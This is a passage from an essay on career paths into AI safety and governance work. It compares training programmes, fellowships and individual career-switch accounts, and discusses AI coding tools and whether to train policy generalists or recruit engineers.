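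On that estimate, the course brought in up to 6% of its students, compared with 31% on the simple before-and-after count. The course cost about £440 a student, or £150,000 in total. That is around £7,500 for each of the 20 newcomers on the lower estimate, or £1,400 for each of the 105 on the before-and-after count. Either would be cheap compared with a fellowship stipend.

The 20 might still have entered the field for other reasons, since public interest in AI grew a lot between 2022 and 2024. The course may also have helped some of the other 85 succeed when they would otherwise have given up. Its results may not apply to governance students now, because it taught alignment and its students looked for work before fellowships were as competitive as they are today.

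BlueDot Impact currently advertises that 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. The figure is hard to interpret because BlueDot doesn't explain how it defines such a role or counts people who already had one. BlueDot also says on the same web page that only a few thousand people are working to make AI go well. A quarter of its 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people, a very large part of that workforce. The two figures are compatible if "impactful" covers a wide range of jobs, or if the 25% comes from a selected group of graduates.

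Career advisers publish less detail. Successif, which advises experienced professionals on moving into work on AI risk, had held more than 400 sessions with over 200 people when it wrote *Challenges from career transitions*. It refers to practices that helped a majority of its clients make successful transitions but gives no count there. High Impact Professionals, which runs a six-week career programme, estimates that it supported more than 50 career changes in 2025. Not all of those changes were into AI, and the estimate may include people who would have moved without help.

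Fellowships report favourable results too. Pivotal's 129 alumni include people now at GovAI, IAPS and the AI Security Institute, but it does not say how many went to each. Fellows rate the programme 8.8 out of 10 for quality, though Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and do not measure research impact. It also funds strong projects for up to six more months, and recently accepted about 90% of extension requests. Fellows on these extensions are still working in AI safety but have not yet found jobs.

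In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Some of the other 46% may have started a doctorate or their own project instead of applying.

Interviews with people who were still trying are less encouraging. Of the 18 experienced professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety*, three had won a career-change grant or a paid fellowship, and seven could no longer justify the effort. Most reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses, conferences and mentoring. Five had focused on independent projects, such as a consultancy. The interviewees were at different stages, so these numbers do not give a success rate, but they cover the kind of person alumni counts usually miss.

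### Four attempts to change direction

The most informative account, *An AI safety career switch postmortem*, is by someone with exactly the combination of skills that employers describe as scarce. The writer, a Canadian resident with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford, reports working for about five years as a software developer, then taking a master's course in international affairs. The writer also studied statistics and calculus, worked through the fast.ai machine-learning course, wrote a thesis on how states should prepare for an AI crisis, completed a government internship, and gave a senior official regular summaries of AI safety research.

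The developer then applied for every government job that sounded related to technology policy, and to organisations involved in a major international report on AI safety, but got no interviews. The account gives several possible reasons, including the small number of jobs in Canada and a lack of solid policy experience. One application included a question about the most impactful area of AI governance the applicant had worked on, and the developer had no good answer.

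Officials and researchers told the Canadian developer that their background sounded extremely well suited to the work, but employers apparently wanted someone who had already done it. This undermines the idea that anyone who combines programming with a policy degree will find employers competing for them. It doesn't show that retooling fails, because it is only one case and a Canadian has fewer nearby employers than someone in Washington or London.

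A former school principal had better luck without any technical background. His account, *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* (2025), describes more than 170 job applications, meetings, courses and projects over a self-funded year. About 40% were applications and work tests, and the rest were split equally among study, meeting people and unpaid projects. He mentored the director of an AI safety organisation, helped BlueDot check the quality of its teaching, and turned down a research manager's job at an AI governance think tank. He then joined Successif as an adviser on AI law and policy, after his own career adviser there referred him.

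He says he may be giving too much credit to his strategy and too little to luck or to being able to work full-time on the career change. His contacts seem to have mattered more than his courses. The adviser who referred him had earlier hosted a conference meeting with him on difficult conversations, a subject he knew from outside AI.

By June 2026, the web designer who doubted the advice to publish had spent about six months on the career change. The designer had redesigned one organisation's website and branding and another's events page, both unpaid, and had received promising enquiries but no confirmed paid contract. The account raises a concern about exploitation, since people who care deeply about AI risk may accept unpaid work for longer than they should.

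Ly had an easier start because she had worked on public policy in the executive and judicial branches of the US government before her engineering job. She entered TechCongress as a communications intern, not as a technologist, and used the internship to meet legislative aides and think-tank researchers. Her case is better evidence for combining careers over several years than for switching quickly.

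### AI tools as a substitute for technical training

AI systems can now write working software from plain instructions, so Clara may be able to do some technical analysis without learning to program. The web designer used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to rebuild one organisation's site and set up a database for it. This example shows how much one person can produce with such a tool, but the designer was already a developer and could tell whether the result worked.

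There seems to be no published trial of policy generalists using AI coding tools to answer technical policy questions. The trial on legal tasks that a GovAI researcher took part in did not test whether AI could supply a technical skill the user lacked. The employers who valued experienced engineers for spotting badly designed AI-written code said so in late 2025, and poor code is a smaller obstacle now.

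Code can also run perfectly and answer the wrong question. Suppose that a company gives Clara a spreadsheet of 200 attempts by its model to break into a test network, ten of them successful. She asks an AI tool how likely an attacker is to succeed at least once in ten tries. It calculates

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The arithmetic is correct. But suppose the model refused to try in 100 of the 200 cases, and the company recorded each refusal as a failure. The success rate among actual attempts would be 10%, and an attacker who had removed the safeguards would have about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

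If the company had marked the refusals in the spreadsheet, a good AI tool would probably notice them, perhaps more reliably than a tired expert. Otherwise, no analysis of the spreadsheet could reveal the problem, and somebody would have to ask the company how it had counted refusals. An AI tool could suggest that question too, if Clara asked it what might be wrong with the data and did not stop at the first answer.

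Checking matters less as the tools become more reliable. Let *e* be the chance that an AI-written analysis contains a serious error and *d* the chance that the person checking it notices. The chance that an error gets through is

*e* × (1 − *d*)

Suppose Clara notices 30% of serious errors and Anil notices 80%. If the tool makes a serious error in 20% of its analyses, Clara will miss one in 14% of analyses and Anil in 4%. With a better tool that makes serious errors in only 5% of its analyses, those figures fall to 3.5% and 1%. Clara with the new tool does slightly better than Anil with the old one.

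These numbers are invented, but they show why neither extreme view of AI tools is convincing. Better tools can make a policy generalist reliable enough for many tasks, such as checking the arithmetic in a briefing or comparing a chip's published specifications with an export threshold. But Anil still lets through fewer errors than Clara when both use the same tool, and that difference is worth paying for when an error could leave a dangerous model on the market. The difference will matter most when a company has an incentive to present its results favourably.

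Anil can also use an AI tool to learn how an agency issues a rule, or to turn a technical argument into a two-page memo. But the tool can't give either of them a colleague's recommendation or a year's experience in a legislator's office. If AI makes both technical and policy knowledge easier to acquire, recommendations and experience may become the scarcer qualifications.

### Training generalists or training engineers

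One argument for teaching engineers about policy is that they can start useful work sooner. TechCongress says it gives its technologists three weeks of orientation on how bills become law and how memos influence policy, then places them in Congress for a year. Clara might need a year of study before she could question a machine-learning expert. The engineers are still learning during their year in Congress, but they are already useful to the office, while Clara's studies produce nothing for an employer until she finishes.

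TechCongress has attracted engineers with little background in government. In its *Meet the Fellows*, a former fellow who began as a hardware engineer at Microsoft calls her career path unconventional but very common among fellows.

Demand for Horizon's fellows also seems strong. Nearly all of them find a host organisation, and most receive several offers, according to Binghamton University. However, the fellows include policy specialists as well as engineers, and hosts do not pay their salaries. The Canadian developer, who had similar training but no organisation to arrange or fund a placement, got no interviews. The placement may therefore be worth more than the training before it.

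Engineers also leave. Only about one in four TechCongress fellows has become a permanent congressional employee. At the current stipend for senior fellows, four fellowships cost almost $390,000 and give Congress about four years of technologists' work. Many of the fellows who left went on to agencies or think tanks. But an office that wants someone to stay for ten years might do better with Clara, who has always wanted to work in policy and has fewer highly paid alternatives.

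Another argument for training generalists is the number of them available. In the invented pool of a thousand applicants, 240 had only policy skill and 140 had only technical depth. Successfully training a tenth of the generalists would produce 24 people with both skills, while a programme for the engineers would have to succeed with 17% of them to produce as many. Nobody knows the real proportions, but if generalists greatly outnumber engineers among applicants, training generalists can be worthwhile even with a fairly low success rate.

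Basic training for generalists is also cheap and could reach many offices. The Canadian developer found that neither the students and teachers on the master's course nor the officials met through it knew what backpropagation was (the method for working out how to adjust a neural network after an error). Few officials need to know the term, but someone who has never seen how developers train a model will struggle to follow an argument about testing one. A 40-hour course for everyone in such a class would cost far less than recruiting an engineer for every office its graduates join.

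The better approach therefore depends on the job. The obvious choice is to teach generalists for posts that involve following a technical briefing and to recruit engineers for original analysis. No good study compares the two approaches for posts that involve questioning experts. A useful study would give similar placements to engineers with policy training and policy graduates with technical training, then ask supervisors who did not know their backgrounds to judge their written work.

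Some organisations could avoid the choice by employing both kinds of people. The Canadian developer suggests that researchers who meet officials should bring a colleague with policy experience, and that officials should bring an analyst who has worked with technical research. Each pair would then have someone who could notice when the other side had misunderstood. A large regulator could do this, but an office that can afford only one AI specialist would still have to find both skills in one person or choose between them.
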